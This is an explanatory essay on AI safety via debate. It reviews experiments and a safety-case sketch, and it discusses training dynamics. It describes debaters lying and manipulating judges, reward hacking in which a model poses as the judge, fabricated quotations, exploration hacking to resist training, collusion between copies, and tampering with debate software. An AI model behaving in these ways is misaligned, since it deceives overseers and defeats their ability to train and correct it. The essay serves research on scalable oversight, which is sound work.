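The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, in which moving second was an advantage, tests a stronger liar than the language-model experiments that came later. Irving and colleagues first trained the judge to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels, all of them on the digit's strokes, and then kept it fixed while the two debaters chose the pixels. Averaged over both speaking orders, the judge was right this often:

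| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar may change its digit | Debate, liar must name its digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

A liar who hasn't committed to a digit wins if the judge picks any wrong digit. Against such a liar, debate improves the judge's accuracy by 11.5 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six. Making the liar commit to a digit adds another 25.5 points with four pixels and 14.5 with six.

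A committed liar could still pick the best lie. For each image, Irving and colleagues played separate games for all nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies worked. They averaged three runs for each lie to reduce the effect of luck. Both debaters simulated 10,000 continuations before every move and used the judge itself to score them, so the liar could test how the judge would react. A debater with a human judge can't do this.

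Even against this liar, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the six-pixel images. The liar won on the other 11.1%, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because the debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of a stroke, so an honest debater couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 has a line. A debater that could search this well and was free to choose its answer would do best to tell the truth about most images and lie about the ones where the liar won.

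A debater could select misleading pixels but couldn't forge any, whereas a debater that uses language can make things up.

### Stories the judge cannot read

By 2024, language models could argue well enough to take both sides of a debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had them debate hard reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Each debater had three turns of up to 150 words, and a tool marked quotations as verified if they matched the text. For comparison, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was true half the time.

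| Judge | Judge alone | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

There were only two answers to choose from, so the language model was guessing until it saw a debate.

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive. A debater wrote several versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. In a tournament of 20 debaters, the more persuasive ones gained more from defending the true answer, and judges became more accurate when such debaters argued against copies of themselves. This benefit depended on having an opponent. When an adviser argued alone, extra persuasiveness helped wrong advisers more than right ones, and judges became less accurate.

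This was encouraging evidence that p might rise as debaters improve, but the liars were holding back. Khan and colleagues report that debaters assigned the wrong answer often conceded. To reduce this, they revised the instructions and gave the liar the most plausible wrong answer available. They also note that all their models had been trained in ways that encourage honesty, and that debate might not work as well with deceptive models. Choosing the best of several arguments doesn't remove this problem if the model rarely writes a good lie.

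When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common reason was that the honest debater had argued weakly for the true answer, usually with badly chosen quotations. Accuracy could therefore rise above 88% with a better honest debater, or fall below it with a better liar.

Much of the honest side's advantage came from verified quotations, which, like the pixels, its opponent couldn't fake. Language-model judges did worse when the debaters could argue but not quote. They did best with quotations and no arguments, because the liar could exploit any free text. Khan and colleagues expect that without a way to verify evidence, a liar could invent a different story in which its answer was right.

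### Questions with nothing hidden

The obvious next test was to let the judge see everything the debaters could see, so that the debaters would have to win by reasoning better. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, two years before the Google DeepMind experiments that trained the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides on nine sets of questions, with four different judges.

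When the questions were about an article hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but all the judges did better still when they could read the article. On mathematics, logic and science questions, where nothing was hidden, debate was better than a single adviser but often no better than letting the judge answer alone. Debate gave GPT-3.5 a statistically significant gain but gave Gemini 1.0 Pro no clear gain. Gemma 7B did worse with a debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself.

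All the debaters did better when defending the true answer. In the story experiment, this advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive, but it did not clearly do so on the questions with nothing hidden. Neither choosing the best of four arguments nor giving the debaters three turns instead of one made judges more accurate, though extra turns should help if answering an opponent's points exposes a lie. Kenton and colleagues call these results mildly negative signs for debate as a training method.

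Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had picked the wrong side. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in eleven of those the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw in the liar's argument, but the judge didn't use the correction, so a capable honest debater still lost. In six of the other twelve, the error came from an ambiguous question, which the liar interpreted to suit its answer. Because they read only debates that the judge had got wrong, their sample can't show how often a correct refutation succeeds.

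### A debater with its own answer

The same paper also tests "open debate", which is closer to what critics of debate are asking about. One debater, the protagonist, defends the answer it prefers, and the other has to defend the alternative. Kenton and colleagues reused their existing debates for this. They asked the model each question directly, then labelled as protagonist whichever copy had defended the model's own answer. That answer was right for 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the questions with images.

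A single adviser defending its own answer convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Training the adviser on those verdicts would therefore reward its mistakes about as much as its correct answers. Compared with the single adviser, a protagonist facing an opponent convinced the judge slightly less often when it was right and much less often when it was wrong. As a made-up example, suppose a single adviser wins 85% of the time whether it is right or wrong, while a protagonist wins 80% of the time when it is right and 50% when it is wrong. Being right then raises the protagonist's win rate by 30 percentage points but doesn't change the adviser's.

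This is good evidence that debate can catch a model's mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it can catch lies. A protagonist with a wrong answer was not trying to deceive anyone, since it had given the same answer when nobody was asking it to persuade a judge. The debaters also did not choose their sides in order to win.

The opponent could not choose its answer either. It was another copy of the same model, so when the protagonist was wrong, the opponent would have given the same wrong answer if asked. It argued for the truth only because the rules required it to. In the 2018 game, where both debaters may give the same answer, the two copies could have agreed on the mistake, and the judge would have heard no objection. Kenton and colleagues suggest letting both debaters choose their answers freely in a future experiment.

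A developer may not, then, need an honest opponent to catch mistakes. If a question has only two possible answers and one is true, forcing the two sides to disagree guarantees that one of them argues for the true answer. However, the opponent must argue for a falsehood whenever the protagonist is right. Questions with many possible answers are harder, because the opponent could reject the protagonist's mistake and defend a different one.

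### People and AI models as judges in 2026

Two studies from October 2026 used newer models than the 2024 debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including supersonic passenger aircraft. On that topic, the debater with the true statement argued that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the other argued that the policy concerned only exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges chose between the two statements before and after the debate.

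The experiment had five versions and 507 participants. In the basic version, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. With a single adviser, accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate seems to have helped these judges, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The debate group began below 50%, so its accuracy might have risen towards 50% if some judges had simply guessed again. The significance test compares the same people before and after the debate, so it doesn't establish that the true side wins more than half of such debates.

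Confident judges were right more often. Among this group and the people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61.3% chose the true statement after reading the debate, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident. Khan and colleagues had found the same pattern, with 94% accuracy among human judges who were at least 75% confident. A developer could therefore make the reward more reliable by ignoring low-confidence verdicts, although this would discard many of the difficult questions.

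For AI judges, the effect of debate on accuracy varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (not quite a statistically significant drop), and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Whether debate makes a judge more accurate is a separate question from whether the judge's verdicts would reward the true side. Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more accurate without the debate, but its verdicts would still have rewarded the true side in 79% of debates. Gemma's verdicts would have slightly favoured the false side.

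The researchers also gave some AI judges a false belief about the topic in their instructions. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 8% of the time, down from 13% before, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. With judges like these, a debater that knew what the judge believed would do far better by lying. The instructions asked the judges to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons, so some may just have been staying in character. People who start with false beliefs may be easier to correct, and in the human experiment debate corrected far more judgments than it spoiled.

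As in 2024, the researchers had trouble getting a model to lie properly. They required each debater to stick to a consistent line of argument, because they worried that models trained to be truthful would drift towards the same position in different words. They acknowledged that fixed statements test how debate performs on average, not how it would perform against a debater looking for the claim its judge is most likely to get wrong.

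Related work on persuasion without an opponent gives some reason to worry about stronger liars. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued for true or false claims in conversations with people. True and false claims were equally persuasive to people who had little confidence in their initial answer, and falsehoods did relatively worse only with people who were already confident of the truth. The truth also had a smaller advantage when a language model was arguing than when a person was, and according to the study, that advantage may shrink further as AI systems become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues found something similar with single advisers, so this result mainly shows how much depends on the opponent.

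### Arguments aimed at the judge's biases

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one side deliberately exploits the judge. They used four detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story most often thought guilty. Both had to stick to the facts of the story. For each story, the researchers produced one ordinary debate and 16 in which one side used a manipulative technique:

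- anchoring the judge on an early piece of information;
- making the argument longer;
- using logical fallacies;
- using technical or legal jargon.

Either side could be the manipulative one, so the researchers could separate the effect of the technique from the effect of being right. Each of the 369 people in the analysis judged one debate. Manipulation moved verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant individually.

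An effect of this size could outweigh the advantage of defending the truth. In the experiment on scientific developments, the true side won 57.6% of the time, 7.6 points more than in an even contest. If both figures applied to the same debates, a liar who manipulated the judge would win slightly more than half the time against an honest opponent. An opponent defending the truth could cancel the liar's advantage by using the same techniques, but it would then be manipulating the judge too. Training on such verdicts could produce debaters that defend true answers with fallacies, which is not an honest strategy.

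The experiment may overstate the danger. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulative side and none away from it, so they selected debates where the manipulation was likely to work. More importantly, they rewrote only the manipulative side's speeches and kept the opponent's from the ordinary debate, so the opponent never responded to the manipulation. In a real debate it could point out the fallacy or explain the jargon, which is the main protection debate is supposed to offer.

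The participants' answers suggest that such a warning might help. Those who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But participants identified the manipulative side after giving their verdict, and people who have already rejected an argument may be more inclined to call it manipulative.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the stories could equally explain it. That side always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two, and the evidence may have been clearer in the two where it spoke first.

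Among the people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. They may have been more careful judges, but the pattern fits the earlier experiments, in which the side with the true answer did best when the judge had concrete evidence to check.

### Debaters nobody has told to be honest

Findings about the judge carry over most easily to debaters that are free to choose their strategy, because a judge reads the same words whatever made the debater write them. If a judge overlooks a correct refutation in a logic puzzle or trusts an argument because it is full of jargon, these debaters can exploit that too. The benefit of evidence that nobody can forge should also carry over, if the subject offers such evidence and the rules let the honest side show it.

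The win rates are less likely to generalize, because they come from liars that sometimes conceded and honest debaters that picked poor quotations. Training debaters to win would probably change both behaviors. It would also let a liar look for techniques that work on its particular judge, as the digit debaters did by searching. A high win rate for the truth against today's liars is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. A successful lie isn't conclusive either, because a better honest debater might have exposed it.

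None of these results show which side a debater would take if free to choose. The open debates come closest, but they show only which answer a model gives when it has no judge to persuade. Carro and colleagues did let models choose in 2025, and the models often moved to the side that a biased judge would presumably like. To find out what debate itself encourages, researchers would have to let both debaters choose their answers, reward them only for winning, and compare their choices throughout training with true answers that the judge never sees.

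## Whether training reaches the honest equilibrium

If an honest debater has a better than even chance of beating a lying one on every question, honesty is the best strategy. But training changes a model in many small steps, and the model might never reach that strategy, or might reach it and then drift away. Irving and colleagues raised both possibilities in 2018.

### Almost at equilibrium

Irving and colleagues hope that debaters close to an equilibrium would sometimes miss an argument but would not set out to mislead the judge.

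The two-by-two game shows how much lying could remain. Each lie lowers a debater's chance of winning by p − 1/2. A debater whose overall win rate is within ε of the best possible could therefore be lying on a share of questions as large as

ε / (p − 1/2)

If ε is one percentage point, this comes to 2.5% of questions at p = 0.9, 10% at p = 0.6, and every question at p = 0.51.

How the judge scores debates also matters. A Go player who is behind often starts a large fight, because it offers some chance of winning and a heavy defeat counts the same as a narrow one. A debater that expects to lose has the same reason to bluff. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the judge rates a debater from −1 to 1. An honest closing statement would leave it slightly behind, at −0.2. A bluff has a 20% chance of putting it just ahead, at 0.1, and an 80% chance of leaving it at −1. If only winning counts, the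 debater should bluff. If the reward is the rating itself, honesty earns −0.2 and bluffing earns −0.78 on average. Irving and colleagues suggest ratings like these, though they are harder for the judge to give than a simple choice of winner.

### Forgetting how to catch a lie

Irving and colleagues also imagine training cycling. Both debaters learn to be honest and, along the way, to expose lies. Once neither debater lies, training no longer rewards exposing lies, and they lose that skill. Then one debater goes back to lying and wins for a while.

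One remedy is to keep a pool of opponents from earlier in training, so that a debater still faces some dishonest ones. The first version of the Go program AlphaGo used such a pool, but later versions did not. Irving and colleagues say a pool sometimes prevents cycles but is not guaranteed to.

The danger of forgetting also makes a long run of honest debates less reassuring. A system could be safe because its debaters never stop being honest, or because debate would quickly correct a debater that became dishonest. If only the first is true, a single large lapse may be enough to make the system unsafe.

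### How honesty could spread

The two-by-two game can also illustrate learning, although it is far simpler than any real training algorithm. Let x be the share of play that is honest. An honest debater meets another honest one with probability x and a liar otherwise, so it wins with probability

x/2 + (1 − x)p = 1/2 + (1 − x)(p − 1/2)

The average debater always wins half the time. Suppose that a way of playing spreads in proportion to how common it already is and how far it beats the average. Then x changes at the rate

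x(1 − x)(p − 1/2)

The table gives the time honest play takes to reach 99%. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparisons mean anything.

| Honest share at the start | p = 0.51 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 460 | 46 | 23 |
| 1% | 919 | 92 | 46 |
| One in a million | 1,841 | 184 | 92 |
| Zero | never | never | never |

Training that starts with honest play at one in a million takes only twice as long as training that starts at one in a hundred, because a rare strategy that wins keeps multiplying. This helps the case for debate, since training needs only some honest play at the start, however rare, rather than an honest model. Real models may start much higher. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026 could already solve a little under two thirds of its mathematics problems.

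Honest play that starts at zero stays at zero, even if it would win every debate. If p, the probability that an honest debater beats a dishonest one, is below 1/2, honest play dies out. At p = 0.4, its share falls from 99% to 1% in 92 units of time.

In practice, training may never reinforce a strategy that the model plays very rarely, because it can't reward an answer it never samples. If a model answers honestly one time in a million and training samples 100,000 answers, there is about a 90% chance that none of them is honest. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) describes this limit for GRPO, an algorithm that has a model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score better than the rest. If the attempts are all identical, they all get the same score, so GRPO has no better attempt to reinforce.

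A single value of x can also hide differences between kinds of question. A model could be honest on almost every question but never on one particular kind, and its average would still be high. The equation treats p as fixed, which is why it produces no cycles. If p falls whenever debaters lack practice against lies, the honest share can rise and fall repeatedly, or settle at a level where lies are just common enough to keep debaters in practice.

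### Stuck in the wrong place

A model can also stop improving while a much better strategy exists. Suppose that in the prime-counting game, Alice hides her extra prime at 16. Bob can expose her only by challenging the upper half of the range four times in a row. If he habitually challenges the lower half, changing one of his four choices gains him nothing, because he still ends up at a number she is right about. If he departs from his habit 1% of the time at each choice, he will make all four changes in one debate out of 100 million.

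Bob is then at a local equilibrium, where no small change of strategy helps him. A global equilibrium requires that no change of any size would help. The difference is central to the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched in 2025 for the UK AI Security Institute. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

The system in their sketch is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which staff reset the data centre. It learns through prover-estimator debate, the protocol in which Bob puts probabilities on Alice's subclaims. The developer would have to show that:

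- training has reached an approximate global equilibrium;
- at any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases;
- continued training keeps that share from growing once the system is in use;
- mistakes that rare cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

To establish that training has reached the equilibrium, the developer would need three further claims. Each calls for different evidence.

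| Claim | Evidence that Buhl and colleagues propose |
|---|---|
| Models that play an approximate equilibrium with realistic computing power exist | A mathematical proof, in which Bob needs only polynomially more computation than Alice |
| Training has converged to a local equilibrium | Further training brings little improvement, and the outputs look roughly reasonable |
| That local equilibrium is approximately global | Some weak theoretical evidence, plus exploration guarantees that nobody yet knows how to obtain |

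The theoretical evidence comes from much simpler games, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. A computer can find the equilibrium efficiently when every strategy fits in a table, but a language model's strategies do not. Buhl and colleagues also expect models to learn debate slowly in some cases. If a model knows something only as a rule of thumb, turning that knowledge into a step-by-step argument could take an enormous tree of claims.

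Ordinary bad luck, like Bob's habit, could keep training from reaching the global equilibrium, and they have no good evidence that it won't. They guess that a model deliberately avoiding better strategies is the greater danger, but they call this "mostly a hunch" and leave the place for supporting evidence blank.

### Exploration hacking

Bob might know which challenges would win and avoid them so that training never reinforces them. This is called exploration hacking, which Jang and colleagues define by two conditions. First, on some of the training questions, the model almost never produces the behaviour the developers want, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. Second, the model is able to produce that behaviour, and might do so if somebody reworded the question.

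A debater could have a motive to accept a loss if it cares about something besides the current debate. In Barnes's example of a plan that would give the model power, the second copy could win by objecting, but training would then make it more likely to object to such plans in future. If it wants such plans to succeed, it has a reason to lose.

The result could look like successful training to a developer, because a flat reward curve is the usual sign of convergence. Jang and colleagues note that a model which avoids all the rewarded behaviour also produces a flat curve, and that a subtler model could let its reward rise for a while as it steers training towards a worse strategy. In debate, the total reward is even less informative, because the two debaters' rewards always add up to the same amount, whether they argue well or both hold back.

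Jang and colleagues tested whether a model could resist training in this way. They fine-tuned language models to follow a specific strategy for underperforming on certain biosecurity or AI research tasks, then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns reward, to try to restore the hidden ability. The models resisted while still performing well on related tasks. Other researchers had earlier found that reinforcement learning mostly recovered abilities that a model hid unless its prompt contained a password. Those models had learned to imitate a weaker model, whereas the newer ones reason before answering and follow a deliberate strategy.

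Monitors could detect these models by reading their reasoning or by watching their actions alone. Adding random noise to the models' weights also exposed them. When Jang and colleagues trained the models on examples of good performance, the hidden ability quickly returned. That training would be hard to use for debate on the questions that matter most, because someone would have to supply examples of refutations that people can't find for themselves.

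These experiments show that a model can resist training, but the researchers had given it the strategy for doing so. They also examined leading models without this modification. Some reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about how they were being trained, and they did so more often when they picked up this information from their environment than when their instructions stated it. Jang and colleagues conclude that such models can already reason about these plans and are limited mainly by a weak tendency to act on them.

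### Collusion

If Alice lies and Bob deliberately lets it pass, they are colluding. Bob loses reward by doing this, because the debate is zero-sum. UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute) posted the sketch online, and in a discussion of it there, a co-author explained why exploration guarantees would help. If Bob is deliberately ignoring a flaw, he could get more reward by pointing it out, a strategy he hasn't tried. Evidence that he isn't passing up reward is therefore also evidence that he isn't colluding.

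If one model plays both sides, it could collude with itself by having Bob stay silent about Alice's lie. Any reward Bob gives up goes to Alice, so silence doesn't lower their combined reward. But training compares Bob's attempts with one another rather than reinforcing the combined reward. Even one attempt that exposes the lie gives training something to reinforce, because it scores higher than silence. Collusion can therefore last only if Bob almost never speaks up, which is the case shown in the row of the learning table that starts at zero.

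Separate runs of the research agent might also work together. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could interfere with the resets meant to isolate its runs from each other, or that the runs could coordinate without communicating because they share the same underlying system.

If the judge is a model, it could collude too. The sketch's author admitted to covering this only briefly, but suggested that the judge could be much less capable than the debaters, perhaps too limited to hack its own exploration. Irving and colleagues also describe how Alice might break into the software that runs the debate and change it so that both debaters win forever. Bob could win by exposing the attempt while it is under way, but he would have no reason to expose it once it had succeeded.

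### Exploration guarantees

An exploration guarantee is evidence that a model isn't forgoing substantial reward from strategies it hasn't tried. Buhl and colleagues list six ideas for getting one:

- train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring;
- have a trusted model make many attempts and keep the best, to estimate how much improvement the debater ought to find;
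- analyse the model's internal workings to judge whether training stopped at an equilibrium or for lack of exploration;
- look for structure in the weights which suggests that some extra training data would have an unusually large effect on reward;
- build models that hack exploration on purpose, and find out which methods force them to explore;
- hold Alice fixed and train Bob further against her, to see whether her reward falls.

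Jang and colleagues have since started building such models. Training Bob further is the test most specific to debate. If Alice has found a strong strategy, a better Bob shouldn't be able to reduce her reward by much. But the test only works if Bob tries. If both copies are holding back, further training won't lower Alice's reward, and the developer will conclude that her strategy is strong. The models that resisted reinforcement learning suggest this could happen in practice. A developer could train a different model as Bob, but it might be too weak to find the flaws.

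Buhl and colleagues say they do not know how to get a robust guarantee, and they call this a major gap in the sketch. They expect any solution to need new methods that look inside the model. They are optimistic because the problem is fairly well defined: researchers need to determine only whether the model is getting less reward than it could, not what counts as scheming. Solving it helps only if the reward is good, because a model that explores more thoroughly will also find more ways to fool a bad judge.

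One commenter on UK AISI's post thought that the sketch had moved most of the alignment problem into this one requirement. An AI might, for example, know a secret password that the developers could check if it told them. It would never reveal the password through random exploration, so training would never reward it for doing so. To be sure that the AI isn't withholding anything like this, the developers would have to ensure that it tells them everything they can verify. The commenter doubted that this would be much easier than aligning the AI in the first place.

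If so, a version of the critics' complaint still applies, because developers who couldn't trust the model's answers would have to trust that it was trying its best.

However, the sketch requires less than the password example suggests. Suppose a test could show that Bob forgoes at most 0.001 of reward per debate on average, and that each refutation he withholds reduces his reward by 0.5. He could then be withholding refutations in at most one debate in 500. That may be acceptable when no single mistake does much harm, which the offline data centre and the resets are meant to ensure. It would not be acceptable if one undetected lie could cause a catastrophe, and Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their argument covers such cases.

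The same commenter thought that exploration might fail even without hacking. The tree of possible arguments is exponentially large, and debaters will probably keep getting better with more training. So developers would need a way to tell when the debaters play well enough to bring out what the model knows.

### Training debaters on stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported an early success at training debaters. It used the same kind of task as Khan and colleagues, in which the debaters can read a story but the judge cannot. A small language model with 8 billion parameters argued both sides, and training reinforced the speeches that made the judge more confident in the speaker's side. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts.

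During training, the model's estimated win rate against an average version of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy in debates between two copies of the model rose by four percentage points. Arnesen and colleagues also trained an adviser to persuade the judge without an opponent, but this did not clearly improve the judge's accuracy.

After training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more words quoted from the story, while the adviser's contained 70% fewer, although this drop was barely significant. By the end of training, 98% of the quoted material in the adviser's second speech had already appeared in its first. A different judge, not used in training, ranked the debaters almost exactly as the original judge had but agreed with it much less about the advisers, so the adviser had apparently learned tricks that worked on one particular judge.

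Refutation contributed surprisingly little to the judges' accuracy. Judges were right 77% of the time after a debate, and 75% of the time when they read speeches for both sides that the speakers wrote without seeing each other's. Either the debaters weren't meaningfully refuting each other, or the judge wasn't benefiting from it. Defenders of debate expect honesty to win because lies can be refuted, so the gain in accuracy doesn't support their explanation very well.

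Arnesen and colleagues also assigned the sides, with one debater always defending the true answer, so the models couldn't learn to choose the honest answer. This fixed the honest share in the learning equation at one half, and they found that training raised p.

### Training debaters on mathematics

Kenton and colleagues let Alice choose any answer in their mathematics debates, and Bob then criticised it. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

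For comparison, Alice was also trained on the judge's verdicts alone, with no critic. She soon learned to hack the reward, earning it by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problems. Her rewards rose while her accuracy fell. Most often, she inserted comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written verdicts shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

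With Bob in the game, she didn't develop these tricks, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and didn't decline afterward. That stability probably matters more than the two extra points, because where nobody knows the true answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

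Accuracy levelled off after about 40% of training. Most of the remaining errors seem to come from limits on what the model could learn, since training it directly on the true answers raised its accuracy only to 77.3%. Imperfect judging might explain the 2.6-point gap between that figure and the accuracy reached through debate, but Kenton and colleagues don't know the cause.

They also looked for cycles by matching versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different points in training. Win rates between two copies of the latest model can't reveal a cycle, because both sides change together. Later Alices did better than earlier ones for about the first 40% of training, and later Bobs for about the first 25%. After that, neither side improved consistently, and no clear cycle appeared. But Alice still got about a quarter of new problems wrong, so Bob always had real errors to find, whereas the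 cycle that Irving and colleagues feared begins when there are hardly any falsehoods left to catch.

Bob shows how a debater can win without being honest, since he has to attack Alice's answer even when it is right. Against the standard judge, he pointed out real gaps in her reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to under fifty words, he mostly bluffed. He invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question, and he easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost up to its level with the stronger judge, though she too resorted to capital letters and accusations. Training can therefore make a model's answers more accurate while its arguments become less honest.

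These benefits also depended on the word limit that stopped Bob from exploiting the judge with long critiques. In early trials, allowing draws or using a critic that didn't train alongside Alice worked no better than having no critic. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. The model could already solve most of the easier problems, which Kenton and colleagues think is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting how long it could reason.

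Kenton and colleagues most directly tested whether honesty can develop from a bad start by instructing Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy was much lower at first, but she gradually learned to ignore the instruction, and her peak accuracy was about the same as usual. This fits the learning equation, in which a rare strategy spreads if it wins. Alice could recover because she still gave some correct answers, which training reinforced. She also wasn't a determined liar, and sometimes revealed that she was supposed to be wrong. The models that Jang and colleagues built to resist training would be a much harder test, because they avoid the behaviour that must be sampled before training can reinforce it. Kenton and colleagues call their own test relatively mild and leave tests of models that have learned to be misaligned for future work.

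## Starting from weaker models and building up

If a capable model might resist debate training, a developer could start with one too weak to resist and use each trained model to help supervise a slightly stronger one. Researchers call this bootstrapping. It gives defenders of debate another way to explain where the honest debater comes from. Developers would not need to find one that already matches the strongest liar, because honesty and strength would increase together over successive models. Whether this works depends on what the process starts from and what each stage passes to the next.

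### Two places to start

When Filan asked Beth Barnes how training would begin, she described two starting points. A developer could train a model from scratch, so that it learns about the world only by making claims and finding out whether people think they are good. Or the developer could take a language model such as GPT-3, which has already learned from a large amount of text, and train it in debate to get it to report what it knows.

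A model trained from scratch doesn't need to be honest beforehand, because it starts with no knowledge or aims. Barnes saw an advantage in using an aligned training signal throughout training but called this approach inefficient. A verdict between two debaters carries at most one bit of information, so ten million verdicts would carry at most 1.25 megabytes, about as much as the text of a long novel, which is very little for a system that is supposed to know more than its judges.

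A pretrained model doesn't need to be honest either. It has learned from both truthful and untruthful writing, so it will give some true answers that debate can reinforce. But this assumes that earlier training hasn't given the model an aim it would try to protect. That is fairly plausible for a model that has only learned to predict text, but less so for today's leading models, which are also trained at length on conversations and practical tasks.

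If debate training comes last, it may not override motives the model has already acquired. The model could learn to debate as one more skill and keep its other aims. Similarly, even if evolution had rewarded honest debate for thousands of generations, people would probably still have an instinct for self-preservation.

Late debate training can still be useful despite that worry. No other known method clearly removes deep-seated aims, and debate may take little human effort to get specific answers from a model that knows a lot, since people only have to judge small points. That would also give developers a commercial reason to use it. Systems that answer questions honestly could also help researchers work out how to align more autonomous ones.

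Self-play gives the debaters what Irving and colleagues call a "natural curriculum", which helps when training starts from scratch, but it doesn't train the judge. In Go, the scoring rules work as well for masters as for beginners, but a human judge of debates may be no more skilled at the end of training than at the start, when both debaters were much weaker. Bootstrapping tries to give the judge a curriculum too.

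### Keeping the judge close behind

Rohin Shah mentioned bootstrapping in the discussion under Google DeepMind's 2024 summary. bhauth had asked what would happen if nobody could explain a concept such as energy to the judge. Shah answered that scaling debate without limit depends on a "universality assumption", which rules out concepts that the judge could never understand. He wasn't very worried that the assumption might be false, because he didn't expect such a large gap between debaters and judge. He would want to "bootstrap alignment" to keep the gap relatively small.

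Shah did not describe the procedure there, but Barnes explained a related method to Filan. In iterated distillation and amplification, developers train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then answers a harder question by giving parts of it to copies of the model, and the developers train a second model to imitate the whole team. They can repeat this with harder and harder questions. In debate, the equivalent would be letting a model from one stage help judge the next stage's debates.

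bhauth thought that even ordinary gaps were too large, and claimed that people fail to understand each other's concepts with every difference of "35 IQ points or so". Shah replied that arguments between people are a poor guide. People have limited time, and they usually try to get each other to understand their whole position, whereas a debate judge only has to rule on one part of it. This is a good answer when the debaters can reduce the dispute to something the judge can check. It doesn't help if even the smallest part still depends on the missing concept.

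bhauth also expected "value drift" at each stage, as in plans for an AI system to improve itself repeatedly. A system built only to answer questions might still develop a goal of its own, and many different goals would give it a reason to gain resources or avoid being switched off. Shah's reply dealt with the gap in understanding but not with drift.

Another commenter agreed that the gaps had to be small and proposed a way to control them. A developer would train one strong model and add noise to its activations until it was only slightly more capable than the last trusted model. The developer could then reduce the noise gradually to create as many intermediate models as needed.

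bhauth thought smaller steps were worth considering but doubted they would reduce drift overall. On this view, parts of a model settle into one of several stable arrangements, and a small increase in capability can tip a part from one arrangement into another, perhaps setting off further changes. The model's behaviour could then change a great deal between two stages that looked close together.

The thread contains no measurements that would settle this. Noise may also remove a model's skill without changing its aims, a drawback neither commenter mentioned. If the strong model learned to deceive during its original training, the weakened copies may have the same tendency. The developer would then have a model of the right strength for the next stage, but no assurance that it was ever honest.

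### One stage in detail

Suppose a company trusts a model, M1, to check the statistics in short research reports, and wants to train a stronger model, M2. One stage might go like this:

1. Two copies of M2 debate whether a report's conclusion is sound.
2. They narrow their disagreement to one calculation.
3. M1 decides which copy is right, and staff recheck a random sample of its verdicts.
4. Training reinforces what the winning copy did.
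5. Once M2 passes a set of tests, it replaces M1 as the judge and the company starts training M3.

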